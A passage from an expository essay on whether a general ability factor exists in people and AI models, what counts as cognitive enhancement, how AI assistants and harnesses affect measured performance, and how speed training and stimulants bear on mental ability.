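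Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a third alternative, mutualism, in 2006, in which abilities help each other grow. A child with a larger vocabulary understands more of a mathematics lesson, and a child who reasons well can work out the meaning of new words. Abilities that were unrelated at first would become correlated as children developed, and g would result from that growth.

Quite different sets of tests produce nearly the same g. Krakauer cites correlations above 0.95 between general factors from separately designed sets. Supporters of a common cause can point to this agreement, but Thomson's theory also predicts close agreement, because two long sets of tests would draw on most of the same elements. The fact that g predicts school results, job performance and health doesn't settle the matter either, because a good summary of test scores could predict them without reflecting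 a common cause.

The theories differ more clearly about the effects of improving a mind. If g is a common resource, a drug that increased it should help with every kind of test, and practising one kind of test should do little for the rest. If Thomson was right, a treatment would help only with tests that use the elements it improved. Under mutualism, a gain in one ability could slowly spread to others. Correlations from a single day of testing can't distinguish these possibilities, so a general factor is not by itself evidence of a single resource that a drug could increase.

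### General factors in AI models

Researchers can run the same analysis on machines by treating each AI model as a person and each benchmark as a test. *AI Cartography* (2026) reports results much closer to one extreme, in which a single general ability accounts for everything the benchmarks have in common, than to the other, in which every benchmark measures a separate, unrelated ability. Many leaderboards are based on the assumption that these abilities are separate.

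Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 language models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They chose 12 tests to represent four of the broad abilities in CHC theory: fluid reasoning, specialised knowledge, reading and writing, and quantitative knowledge. All the correlations between test scores were positive, with an average of 0.73, and the general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance.

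However, the four broad abilities did not appear. The planned model gave impossible results, including negative variances, and the data supported only one smaller factor, which combined knowledge with reading. The correlations between tests suggest a reason. HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most plausible continuation of a scene, was meant to measure fluid reasoning, but it correlated at 0.95 with a reading test and at only 0.45 with elementary mathematics problems, another fluid reasoning test.

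The general factor was stronger than is typical in people, and Ilić and Gignac suggest some reasons. Their tests had a median of 300 questions, far more than a person could answer without tiring, so chance affected the scores less. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation dropped to 0.63, which is still higher than in people. The tests were also all in text, and none measured spatial ability. Nine of the 12 came from one multiple-choice benchmark, MMLU, so a model that handled its format well would have had an advantage on most of the tests.

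Analyses from 2026 used newer models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) examined 156 models on ten benchmarks and found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variance. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a leaderboard from July 2026 that included tests of paid professional work. It analysed 96 configurations (each one model at one reasoning setting) with complete scores on 12 benchmarks, and the first component accounted for 79% of the variance.

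Krakauer collected scores for 39 models, released from 2019 to 2025, on 14 benchmarks. Most of the possible scores were missing, because developers rarely run old benchmarks on new models or new benchmarks on old ones. Nineteen models had complete data on five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Among these models, the first component explained 90% of the variance in scores.

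| Study | Models | Tests | Share of total variance | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | General factor alongside a smaller factor |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% | Single factor |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% | First component |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | First component |

These shares differ partly because the studies used different methods. By the formula above, 12 tests with an average correlation of 0.73 would have a first component that explains about 75% of the variance, so Ilić and Gignac's 66% is closer to the other results than it looks.

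Some studies find more than one factor. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that there were three factors. Zhu points out that the number depends heavily on the rule for which factors to keep, and cites another study that kept eight. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes an analysis with a large general component and a second component nicknamed "Claudiness", which combined strong programming with weak vision and mathematics and was common in Anthropic's Claude models.

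The smaller factors have some practical value. Zhu withheld each test of professional work in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11 benchmarks. A simple average of those benchmarks accounted for 77% of the variance in the withheld scores, and three factors accounted for 81%. A buyer comparing two models can therefore rely mostly on the average score, though the smaller factors could matter if the models are close.

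### Whether the factor is weakening

Krakauer also divided the models by release date and repeated the analysis on four of the benchmarks, leaving out graduate-level science.

| Period | Models | First component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

He thinks all abilities rose together because in 2023 every company took the same approach of building larger models and training them on more data. Companies then began to specialise, and some built models that reason at length before they answer.

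This may be right, but the 64% figure is very weak evidence for it. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so the first component would have explained at least a third of the variance even if the benchmarks had nothing in common. Krakauer himself says the sample is too small to test. By late 2024 the best models also scored close to full marks on some of these benchmarks, and a test that nearly every model passes can't show much about how they differ.

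The earlier fall is better supported. With the science benchmark included, the share dropped from 92% to 77% between the two middle periods, which had seven models each. Krakauer argues that general progress can't explain this, because models released within six months of each other are nearly contemporaries. However, only the later period lasted six months. The earlier one lasted 13 months, so progress during it could have inflated the 92% figure.

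Over the same two periods, the models' average score rose from 59% to 80%. The models became much more capable while their general factor, if anything, weakened, so the distinction between the level of ability and the strength of the general factor matters in practice.

Most computer scientists use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a system that matches human ability. Gignac and Szodorai proposed using it for the positive manifold instead, on the grounds that psychologists find general intelligence in people at every level of ability. Krakauer likewise thinks that a claim to be approaching AGI should be a claim about correlations. This usage is consistent with psychology, but it means that a population of weak models could have AGI and that a single model considered alone could not show it, however capable it was. The usage therefore doesn't help determine whether a new model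 is more intelligent than an old one.

Krakauer also claims that models trade some abilities off against others. After he subtracted the first component from the scores on the five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. But the subtraction itself produces a negative average. It removes what the five scores have in common, so each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, and a model that is above its own average on one benchmark has to be below it on another. For five benchmarks with similar weights, the average correlation has to be about −0.25. The correlations that stayed positive, such as those between competition mathematics and graduate-level science and between school mathematics and programming, are more informative.

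### Other reasons for AI scores to correlate

A sample of AI models differs from a sample of people in ways that could create or exaggerate a general factor. Krakauer identifies three: companies release successively better models, train them on much of the same data, and tune them for known benchmarks.

The order of release is the easiest explanation to check. If later models are better at everything, any two benchmarks will correlate, just as height and vocabulary do among children of different ages. Krakauer therefore fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only the amount by which each model was above or below the line. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance, depending on the benchmark. After he removed this trend, all ten correlations among the five benchmarks were still positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance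 fell from 90% to 77%.

Zhu did a similar check on the larger set of models. The first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the margin of error was wide enough to include no fall. Parallel analysis still supported only one factor. So the steady improvement of models inflates the general factor but doesn't account for most of it. These checks may even remove too much, since some of what they subtract is real progress.

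Models released in the same month can still differ widely in size, the number of adjustable parameters they contain. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that general factors in AI studies are largely a stand-in for size. Across 19 reasoning tasks on a public leaderboard, the average correlation was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted what size alone would predict.

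He also fitted a factor model that took size into account, in which the largest factor had 41% of the common variance instead of 72%. This drop doesn't strongly support his argument, because he got the same 41% from a version that ignored size and only allowed for the S-shaped relation between ability and success.

The general factor may be real even if size explains much of it. A bigger model may do better at everything because size is a common resource of the kind Spearman had in mind. Developers can test this directly, which psychologists can't do with people. Ilić and Gignac describe an experiment in which Google researchers built versions of one model, PaLM 2, with about 4 to 16 billion parameters and ran them on 27 benchmarks. Performance improved with size, though not at the same rate on every test. This is experimental evidence that, in machines, at least one cause raises many scores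 at once.

Shared training data is harder to rule out. A company that collects more text from the internet gets more law, medicine and programming at the same time. Its model could improve on all three even if answering legal questions and writing programs had no process in common. Controlling for release date doesn't remove this effect, because two models released on the same day may have learned from very different amounts of text. To test for it properly, researchers would need to vary the amount of text on each subject separately during training and check whether the scores still rose together.

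Tuning for benchmarks could raise or lower the correlations. A company that prepares its model for all the famous benchmarks will raise those scores together, while one that concentrates on programming will raise mainly its programming scores. Tests that developers have had less reason to prepare for can help show whether tuning explains the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that psychologists use on people: Raven's matrices, a search for tokens hidden in boxes, and a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning. Across ten models, the average result on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average on 11 standard benchmarks. This suggests that the general factor is more than a product of tuning, although ten models is a small sample and none of these correlations is adjusted for release date. The picture version of Raven's matrices, a classic test of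 fluid reasoning in people, correlated with the benchmark average at only 0.09.

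## What counts as cognitive enhancement

A general factor describes how members of a group differ, whereas enhancement refers to a change that lets a person or machine do mental work they could not do before, such as after a pill, a course or a software update. In *Cognitive Enhancement*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2009) define it broadly as the "amplification or extension of core capacities of the mind" through better systems for processing information, whether internal, like the brain, or external, like a computer. The core capacities are perceiving, attending, understanding, remembering, and using information to guide behaviour.

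### Core capacities and mere skills

Bostrom and Sandberg's definition covers coffee, education, meditation, drugs, brain implants, and pen and paper. They think computing has so far done more than any biological method to increase people's ability to process information. The definition excludes narrow skills and knowledge of a particular subject. Memorising a list of French verbs, for example, doesn't count, because it doesn't improve the student's memory in general. Schooling counts only in part, because teachers pass on facts as well as trying to improve concentration, memory and critical thinking.

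This distinction is hard to apply, as one of Bostrom and Sandberg's own examples shows. In the method of loci, a memory technique from antiquity, a person imagines walking through a building and leaving an object in each room to stand for an item on a list, then retraces the route to recall the list. Researchers who compared competitors at the World Memory Championships with ordinary people found no systematic differences in brain anatomy, but the competitors made unusually heavy use of brain areas for spatial navigation while memorising. Nearly all the competitors said they used the method of loci, so they had apparently learned a better way to use an ordinary memory.

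Bostrom and Sandberg treat the technique as a classic enhancement. They also report that such techniques work best on unrelated items, such as strings of digits, and don't seem to help in complex everyday activities. That sounds more like a narrow skill. Still, a technique for memorising any list is broader than knowing one list by heart. Breadth is a matter of degree, so anyone defining enhancement has to say how much breadth it requires.

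### Going beyond health

Many bioethicists also require an enhancement to do more than maintain or restore health. Earp, Sandberg and colleagues (2014) call this the "not-medicine" approach in *When is diminishment a form of enhancement?* Bostrom and Sandberg accept a version of it, since they don't count the repair of a specific defect as enhancement. Carter and Pritchard (2019), in *The Epistemology of Cognitive Enhancement*, similarly class a treatment that slows Alzheimer's disease as therapy.

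In *Cognitive enhancement*, Grinschgl (2025) restricts the term to healthy people because researchers can't assume that a result in patients will hold in healthy volunteers. This is a good reason to keep the two bodies of evidence separate, but it doesn't show that patients and healthy people gain different things.

Bostrom and Sandberg themselves doubt that the distinction between treatment and enhancement matters much. Someone with a naturally poor memory might take a drug to improve it and still remember less than a person with early Alzheimer's disease whose memory used to be excellent. Only the first has had an enhancement. *Well-being and enhancement* (Hirsch, 2025) describes a well-known case from outside psychology. Two boys are equally short, one because of a hormone disorder and the other because of his genes, and other children bully them both. Growth hormone would be a treatment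 for the first boy and an enhancement for the second, although the benefit would be the same. Laser eye surgery can be both, because it can correct short sight and leave the patient with better than normal vision.

Researchers can measure a cognitive gain without considering a person's diagnosis. If a drug lets two people repeat eight digits instead of six, their thresholds have risen equally, whatever their diagnoses. The diagnosis may still affect who pays for the drug and who else could expect to benefit.

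Erler and Forlini (2020), in *Neuroenhancement*, point out that definitions also differ in which methods they include. Some include education and exercise, while others cover only biomedical methods such as drugs and brain stimulation. Survey estimates of how many students use cognitive enhancement can therefore vary widely depending on whether researchers count coffee.

### Enhancement as a better life

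In 2011, Savulescu, Sandberg and Kahane distinguished enhancing a function, such as vision or intelligence, from enhancing a human being. On their welfarist account, as Hirsch describes it, a biological or psychological state enhances a person if it raises the chance of a good life in that person's circumstances. It doesn't matter whether the person was ill beforehand or whether any function increased.

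Earp and colleagues conclude that weakening a capacity can enhance the person. A soldier might be better off if a drug reduced the emotional force of his wartime memories. Some people remember their own past in such detail that it interferes with daily life, and they might also benefit from a weaker memory. Earp and colleagues exclude cases in which the weakening is only a means to a stronger capacity. Magnetic stimulation, for example, can improve recall by disrupting one part of verbal memory, which stops similar-sounding words from interfering with each other. This differs from the soldier's case, where the capacity that matters is itself reduced.

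One objection to the welfarist definition is that almost anything can qualify. According to a commentary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), it could include good medical care, nutrition, sports training, academic study and moral teaching. Erler and Forlini prefer a definition that doesn't build in an ethical judgement. They add that people who weaken one mental function usually do so to improve another, such as mood, so a definition based on functions can cover many of the same cases as the welfarist one. Hirsch argues that the welfarists never define well-being adequately, and that their account is better used to give reasons for or against an intervention than to define enhancement.

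Hirsch's verdict seems right, at least for cognitive ability. If a drug raises two people's reasoning ability by the same amount, one may become happier while the other becomes bored with her job and miserable. On the welfarist account, only the first has been enhanced, but a psychologist testing whether reasoning improved should give the same answer for both. The account helps someone decide whether to take the drug, but it can't be used to measure the drug's effect on reasoning.

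Earp and colleagues' cases matter for testing because they suggest that a gain in one capacity may come with a loss elsewhere. Bostrom and Sandberg describe mice that researchers genetically modified to learn and remember better, but that also became more sensitive to some kinds of pain. Other modifications improved recognition memory without improving other kinds of learning, or made the animals slower to unlearn a fear. Anyone who reported only the improved memory test would have missed these other effects.

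### How the methods differ

*Hacking the Brain* (Dresler et al., 2019) argues against treating cognitive enhancement as a single phenomenon. It sorts the methods into biochemical, physical and behavioural, and distinguishes them along seven dimensions. The examples in the table come from Bostrom and Sandberg and from Erler and Forlini.

| Dimension | Example |
|---|---|
| Mode of action | Caffeine acts chemically, magnetic stimulation changes how excitable the brain's cortex is, and the method of loci is a learned strategy |
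| Domain of action | The method of loci helps with memorising, while caffeine mainly reduces tiredness |
| Personal factors | Modafinil, a drug for narcolepsy, improved working memory most in people who began with low scores |
| Time scale | Stimulants kept people performing better than naps did over 24 hours without sleep, but naps did better over 48 hours |
| Side effects | Magnetic stimulation carries a risk of epileptic seizures |
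| Availability | People can buy devices that pass a weak current through the brain, whereas magnetic stimulation needs a clinic |
| Social acceptance | Education is widely accepted, while drug use by healthy students is contested |

The last three dimensions matter a lot to a prospective user, but they are irrelevant to whether ability has increased. The others are relevant, and they affect which tests a researcher should give, to whom, and how long after the treatment. For example, a researcher can't tell from a test of digit memory an hour after a dose whether a student will reason better next month.

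### Four questions about a claimed gain

No single definition here is enough to assess the student's pill, the minister's school year and the company's new model, but together the definitions raise four questions that apply to all three.

1. Is it the same subject before and after?
2. Did ability rise, or only performance?
3. Is the improved capacity a general one?
4. Does the gain survive removal of the aid?

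The question of who is enhanced comes from a case in Bostrom and Sandberg's discussion of reproduction. Parents who choose among embryos may have a child with greater capacities than another child they could have had, but no existing person has improved. If an early embryo is genetically engineered, it may even be unclear whether the result is a new individual or the same one in altered form.

Ability needs to be distinguished from performance because a drug may improve performance without improving ability. Erler and Forlini report that some users of "smart drugs" attribute at least part of their extra productivity to motivation and energy. A student who works three hours longer because she feels more motivated may write a better essay without being able to solve harder problems than before.

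Asking about generality lets us apply Bostrom and Sandberg's exclusion of narrow skills by reporting how far an improvement extends, without fixing a cut-off. Bostrom and Sandberg also observe that people who rely on outside technology or drugs may be impaired if the supply is interrupted. They don't think this makes such aids bad, since the same objection would apply to agriculture. But whether the improvement lasts after the aid is removed does affect what we can say has improved.

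### Seven cases

A claim can fail one of these tests and still describe something valuable. The table shows the pattern of answers for seven cases.

| Case | Same subject? | Did ability rise? | General? | Survives removal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee after a sleepless night | Yes | Probably not, as performance returns towards its usual limit | Fairly, since alertness helps with many tasks | No |
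| Memory technique | Yes | Yes, for memorising lists | No | Yes, while the person remembers how to use it |
| Rehearsed test items | Yes | No, beyond those items | No | Yes, until the person forgets the answers |
| Calculator | Yes | Only for the person and calculator together | No | No |
| Model given longer to think | Yes | Depends on the time allowed when defining ability | Often, for problems that need reasoning | No |
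| Retrained model | Arguable | Yes, if it does better on unseen tasks | Depends on the training | Yes |
| Successor model | No | The new model may be abler than the old one | Depends on the models | No aid to remove |

Defining ability as what someone can do under favourable conditions doesn't settle whether coffee increases it. If favourable conditions mean a good night's sleep, coffee helps a tired person get back to an ability she already had. If coffee also took a rested person past her usual limit, it would count as an enhancement only if coffee was not itself one of the favourable conditions. Researchers have to decide whether to count coffee as one of those conditions before the test, for example by choosing to compare rested people with and without caffeine.

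The same choice arises when a model gets more inference compute, which gives it more time to think. Its parameters stay the same, so the model itself hasn't changed. If a student solves a harder problem when given an extra hour, an examiner would normally say that the hour let her show what she could do. But if ability means what she can do in one hour, her two results aren't comparable because she worked under different conditions. Training the model to make better use of long reasoning would be different, since the model would then do better in the same amount of time.

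The test of removal isn't enough on its own, because rehearsed items pass it easily. A candidate who has memorized 40 answers still knows them in the exam, though she may have learned little else.

Retraining a model is roughly comparable to sending a pupil to school, because the developer adjusts an existing set of numbers. Light retraining on a few thousand examples leaves most of the old model's behaviour in place, so it is natural to call the result the same model. After very extensive retraining, that description is harder to justify, as it is for the engineered embryo. A successor trained from scratch is a different system. When people say that a chatbot has become smarter, they may mean the product, which keeps its name while the company replaces the model behind it. A school can raise its average exam mark in a similar way, by admitting abler pupils, without any pupil learning more.

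### Tools and the boundary of the mind

Definitions of cognitive enhancement differ most sharply on whether external tools such as calculators count. Bostrom and Sandberg expressly include them. Grinschgl calls such help indirect and external, and contrasts it with direct improvement that is not mediated by technology. Her example of indirect help is cognitive offloading, such as storing information on a phone instead of memorising it. In a 2021 experiment, Grinschgl and two colleagues found that offloading improved people's performance on a task but weakened their memory of the material.

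Asking whether a gain lasts after a tool is taken away assumes that the tool is not part of the person. Andy Clark and David Chalmers challenged this assumption in *The Extended Mind* (1998). In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and always carries a notebook in which he writes everything he needs to know. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and goes there too.

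Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, because the information was stored where she could use it. Otto's notebook entry plays the same part in his life. If something counts as a belief because of the part it plays rather than where it is stored, then Otto also had the belief before he looked, and the notebook is part of his memory. Clark and Chalmers don't extend this to every object that contains information. Otto nearly always has his notebook with him, can consult it easily, and trusts its contents without checking, and he accepted the information when he wrote it down.

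If "The Extended Mind" is right, testing Otto without his notebook is like testing Inga after damaging her brain. The result would be accurate but a strange measure of what she can normally remember.

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa replied in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001) that a process can depend on an object without including it. They also argued that marks in a notebook, unlike thoughts, have meaning only because people agree to read them in a certain way. Robert Rupert, in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004), objected that human memory has characteristic patterns that notebooks lack. For example, people remember material better if they had to work out part of it themselves. Such findings would not hold for a category that included both Inga's memory and Otto's notebook. Defenders of the extended mind can answer that a memory could lack these patterns and still be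 a memory, because they are details of how human memory happens to work.

Rupert's objection matters most for test design, because a method that predicts how Inga learns may fail for Otto and his notebook. But a tester doesn't have to settle the philosophical dispute to measure Otto both with the notebook and without it. The two results answer different practical questions, such as whether he can get to the museum and whether he could cope if he lost the notebook.

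Carter and Pritchard describe a case which suggests that the boundary of the skull may matter less than it seems to. Surgeons put a chip in a man's brain without his knowledge, and whenever he wonders which direction he is facing, the chip gives him a correct belief. He has no idea why he is always right. Although the chip is inside his head, he is worse off than someone with an identical chip who understands where the beliefs come from.

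Carter and Pritchard also compare a detective, Lestrade, with a colleague. Genetic enhancement has made Lestrade much better at seeing how facts explain one another, and from ten facts he works out which of three suspects is the murderer. The colleague learns the name from him, so both know who did it, but only Lestrade understands why it must be that person. Carter and Pritchard conclude that cognitive enhancement should aim at cognitive achievement, roughly success through one's own ability, instead of at accumulating knowledge. They think this is compatible with extended cognition, so a tool could in principle be part of the ability. But someone who copies an answer from a chatbot is in the same position as the colleague.

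Chatbots also only partly meet Clark and Chalmers's conditions. A phone makes a chatbot available almost all the time, but a sensible user checks important answers, so she doesn't trust it as Otto trusts his notebook. If she never checks, the chatbot comes closer to meeting the conditions, but she is more likely to be misled.

### With and without an AI assistant

In 2009, Bostrom and Sandberg thought that people could leave storing and retrieving information to computers, but could not rely on them as much for the knowledge and strategies that connect information to skilled thinking. Language models now supply some of both, and researchers have begun to test what users can do once they no longer have the model.

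Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a trial in a Turkish high school, reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). Nearly a thousand students reviewed mathematics with their teachers, practised problems and then took an exam without aids. During practice, one group had only their notes and textbooks. Another could use a standard chat interface to GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. A third could use a tutoring version of the same model, which the researchers had instructed to give hints designed by teachers and not to give away the answer.

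| Group | Practice marks compared with the notes-only group | Exam marks compared with the notes-only group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chat | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring version | 127% higher | No clear difference |

In the exam, students who had used standard chat did worse than their classmates, and those who had used the tutoring version did about the same. The standard chat group didn't realise that they had learned less. From the practice marks alone, both versions would seem to have made the students much better at mathematics.

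Every group had some practice before the exam, so the most likely explanation for the 17% difference is that students with standard chat gained less from practice than the others did, perhaps because they copied solutions. The trial doesn't show that they knew less mathematics afterwards than before. Since the exam came straight after the practice, it also can't show what months of use would do.

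A smaller trial found something similar among adults. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 mostly junior software engineers complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, which everyone took without the assistant, this group averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those who had written the code by hand. The AI group had finished the tasks slightly faster, but the difference could have been due to chance.

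Engineers who asked the assistant for explanations tended to do better on the quiz than those who had it write the code. This agrees with the better exam results of the tutoring group in Turkey, but it is weaker evidence because the engineers chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations may already have been more interested in learning.

In both trials, people with the assistant got at least as much done as people without it, but learned no more. An employer who will always provide the assistant might reasonably care most about the assisted result. A teacher, or anyone who expects the engineers to notice the assistant's mistakes, has more reason to care about the exam.

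### Testing a model or a system

AI evaluators face the same choice when they decide which parts of a machine to test. ARC Prize published two ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features. The difference of 37.2 percentage points came from the software around the model.

Even the Standard score of 62.7% measures a model combined with software, because a language model can only produce text and needs software to show it each screen and pass on its moves. The gap may also overstate the difference in play, because the scoring penalises extra actions so heavily.

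The choice of harness becomes more important when someone compares two models. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with the Standard harness, about 92 points below Astra's best score. Changing the model first attributes 55 of those points to the new model and 37 to the new harness. But if Sol would have scored 50% with OpenAI's memory features, changing the harness first would add about 42 points, and changing the model another 50. To say how much each contributed, a tester needs both models' scores with both harnesses. If the new model makes better use of the memory features than the old one, part of the gain comes from combining the new model with the new harness.

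Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, that tests should cover the whole AI system, including its built-in tools. Companies often don't disclose how their systems work, and the parts may be hard to separate. A score for the model alone would also poorly predict how the system behaves when people use it. Finally, the human brain has specialised parts too, and people are tested without disabling any of them.

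The practical arguments are strong, especially for a buyer, who will use the whole system. The comparison with the brain is weaker, because an engineer can quickly replace a harness without changing the model, while a person can't replace her visual system with a better one. A score for a whole system is therefore informative only if the evaluator says which harness it included, and it can't by itself support a claim that the model has improved.

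Burnell and colleagues acknowledge much the same difficulty. If the harness counts, the intelligence that testers attribute to a model depends on the software around it. They compare this to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. They also worry that tools could change what a test measures. When a system looks up historical events on the internet, the test measures how well it searches rather than how well it remembers history.

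A proposed minimum requirement is that people in the comparison group have the same tools as the AI system. This makes the comparison fairer, but scores obtained with web search don't measure memory. To measure memory, the tester would have to turn off the system's search and take away the people's phones. To find out who can answer a history question by the end of the day, the tester should let both the people and the system keep their tools.

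## Speed, and many minds working in parallel

Speed is how quickly a mind reaches a result of a given quality, and it partly determines whether someone can answer a question by the end of the day. The quality has to stay fixed because almost anyone can finish sooner by doing worse work.

Suppose a translator used to return contracts after two days and now returns them after one. She has become faster only if, working alone, she needs fewer hours to produce a translation that is just as good. If the client set a tighter deadline and the translations got worse, she has just been given less time. If she now also works in the evenings, she is putting in more effort at the same speed. If she splits each contract with a colleague, two people are working at the old pace.

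### Timed and untimed tests

Psychologists use two kinds of test to measure speed separately from the level of difficulty a person can handle. A speed test has items that nearly everyone would get right with enough time, such as copying the symbols that stand for a row of digits. The score is the number finished before time runs out. A power test has items that get harder and no strict time limit, so the score reflects the hardest items a person can solve, much like Carroll's threshold.

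Many tests mix the two, so the time limit can decide who does better. Imagine a test of 40 items arranged from easy to hard. One pupil can solve the first 30, taking two minutes on each, while another can solve only the first 20 but takes one minute on each. The quick pupil leads by 20 items to 10 after 20 minutes, but the slow pupil leads by 30 to 20 after an hour.

Time pressure also lowers the quality of expert work. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* examines 11 world championship chess matches in which each player had 150 minutes for the first 40 moves. Players spent the most time per move in the middle of the game, then sped up as the deadline approached. Their expected rate of blunders rose until move 40 and dropped sharply once they had more time. The positions can't have become much easier in a move or two, so the clock probably caused many of those blunders.

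### Reaction time and IQ

In a simple reaction-time test, a person presses a button as soon as a light comes on. In a choice test, there are several lights, each with its own button. People with higher IQs tend to respond faster on both, so IQ correlates negatively with reaction time. *Intelligence and speed of information-processing* (Sheppard and Vernon, 2008) reviewed 172 studies and found an average correlation of about −0.24 between intelligence and measures of mental speed. Grudnik and Kranzler's 2001 meta-analysis covered inspection time, the shortest glimpse at which someone can tell which of two lines is longer. Its correlation with intelligence was −0.30, or −0.51 after they corrected for measurement error and for samples with a narrow range of ability.

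That narrow range matters because many of these studies tested university students. Deary, Der and Ford (2001), in *Reaction times and intelligence differences*, tested 900 Scots in their fifties, whose ability varied much more. Intelligence test scores correlated at −0.31 with simple reaction time and −0.49 with choice reaction time. Even the stronger correlation leaves about three-quarters of the variance in scores unexplained. The intelligence test also had a time limit, which would have favoured fast people whether or not they could solve harder problems.

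The relation between speed and intelligence can reverse when problems get hard. Schirner, Deco and Ritter (2023), in *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing*, used data from the Human Connectome Project, a large American brain-imaging study. People with higher fluid intelligence scores solved easy pattern puzzles faster but took longer over hard ones. The researchers also built computer models of 650 participants' brains. When the regions of a model were less synchronised, its decision circuits settled on an answer sooner, before they had combined all the evidence.

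The high scorers were faster on the puzzles that both groups solved, and only those puzzles allow a fair comparison of speed in the sense used here. On hard puzzles, many low scorers answer quickly and get it wrong, so the high scorers' longer times there don't show that they think more slowly.

### Training speed in old age

If speed limits other abilities, making people faster should help them with other mental work. An American trial called ACTIVE tested this by randomly assigning 2,802 volunteers aged 65 and over to training in memory, reasoning or speed, or to a control group that had no contact with trainers. Each course had ten sessions of 60 to 75 minutes over five to six weeks. The speed group searched for objects on a computer screen as the displays became more complex and disappeared sooner. At 11 and 35 months, a random subset of people who had attended at least eight sessions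 could take up to four booster sessions.

The outcome test fits the definition of speed well because it fixes accuracy at 75% and measures the shortest display time at which a person can identify and locate objects that accurately. Right after training, 87% of the speed group had reliably improved. *Ten-Year Effects of the ACTIVE Cognitive Training Trial* (Rebok, Ball and colleagues, 2014) still found an effect of 0.66 standard deviations a decade later. By then, 70.7% of the speed group were at or above their starting level, compared with 48.8% of the controls. Only 44% of the original participants remained, but drop-out rates were similar across the groups.

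The gain from speed training hardly carried over to other abilities. In the first two years, the speed group did no better than the controls on the memory and reasoning tests. Patient Care Online's *Cognitive training helps seniors keep mental snap and crackle* reported that at five years, people who had boosters did better on a test of speed at everyday tasks, with an effect of 0.30. At ten years, Rebok and colleagues found no effect of training or boosters on any performance-based test of daily function.

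People in the speed group reported less difficulty with tasks such as shopping and managing money, with an effect size of 0.36. But the memory group reported a larger benefit, 0.48, even though its memory scores were by then no better than the controls'. Gains in the trained ability are therefore unlikely to explain these reports. The controls had no training sessions, so the trained groups may have felt more capable because of the social contact or because they expected to benefit.

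The latest follow-up, *Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years* (Coe, Miller and colleagues, 2026), linked 2,021 participants to their insurance records from Medicare, the American public health programme for older people. It compared rates of dementia diagnosis using the hazard ratio, which is below 1 if the trained group's rate is lower than the controls'.

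| Group | Diagnosed with dementia | Hazard ratio against controls (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | 48.7% | – |
| All speed training | 43.6% | 0.87 (0.72 to 1.05) |
| Speed training with boosters | 39.8% | 0.75 (0.59 to 0.95) |
| Speed training without boosters, though eligible | 45.8% | 1.01 (0.81 to 1.27) |

The 25% lower rate of diagnosis in NIH's *Cognitive speed training over weeks may delay the diagnosis of dementia* (2026) applies to the people offered boosters. The speed group as a whole had no statistically significant reduction. People eligible for boosters had attended most of their sessions, so they may have been healthier or more diligent than the average control. However, eligible people without boosters had the same rate as the controls, which makes this explanation less likely.

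A comparison within the speed group avoids the problem, because eligible people were randomly chosen to be offered boosters. Those offered boosters had a hazard ratio of 0.81 compared with those who weren't, with an interval from 0.66 to 1.00, so the evidence is borderline. Coe and colleagues also left the boosters out of their preregistration, the public plan of an analysis, though they say this was inadvertent and the boosters had always been part of the trial. One of them, Karlene Ball, owns stock in the company that sells the training software.

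*A Workshop on Cognitive Aging and Impairment in the 9/11-Exposed Population* reports an earlier ten-year analysis of ACTIVE that defined dementia by interviews and tests instead of insurance records. The hazard ratio for speed training was 0.71, with an interval from 0.50 to 0.998. Both results suggest that speed training lowers the risk of dementia, but they come from the same participants and are close to the threshold of significance. If the effect is real, the training helped people keep their abilities for longer, which would be valuable even if it never made them better at reasoning.

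### Stimulants and the chess clock

Stimulants act within hours, and chess is a convenient way to test them because games are timed. In *Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess* (Franke et al., 2017), 39 male players took each of the three drugs and a placebo at different times. They played twenty 15-minute games on each drug and on the placebo, against a chess program adjusted to their strength.

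All three drugs made the players think for longer, and they lost more games by running out of time. Over all 3,059 games, none of the drugs affected the results. The researchers then left out the games lost on time. In the remaining 2,876, players scored significantly higher on modafinil and methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin) than on the placebo. The difference was around 3 to 4 percentage points, according to Mihailov and Savulescu (2018), in *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement*.

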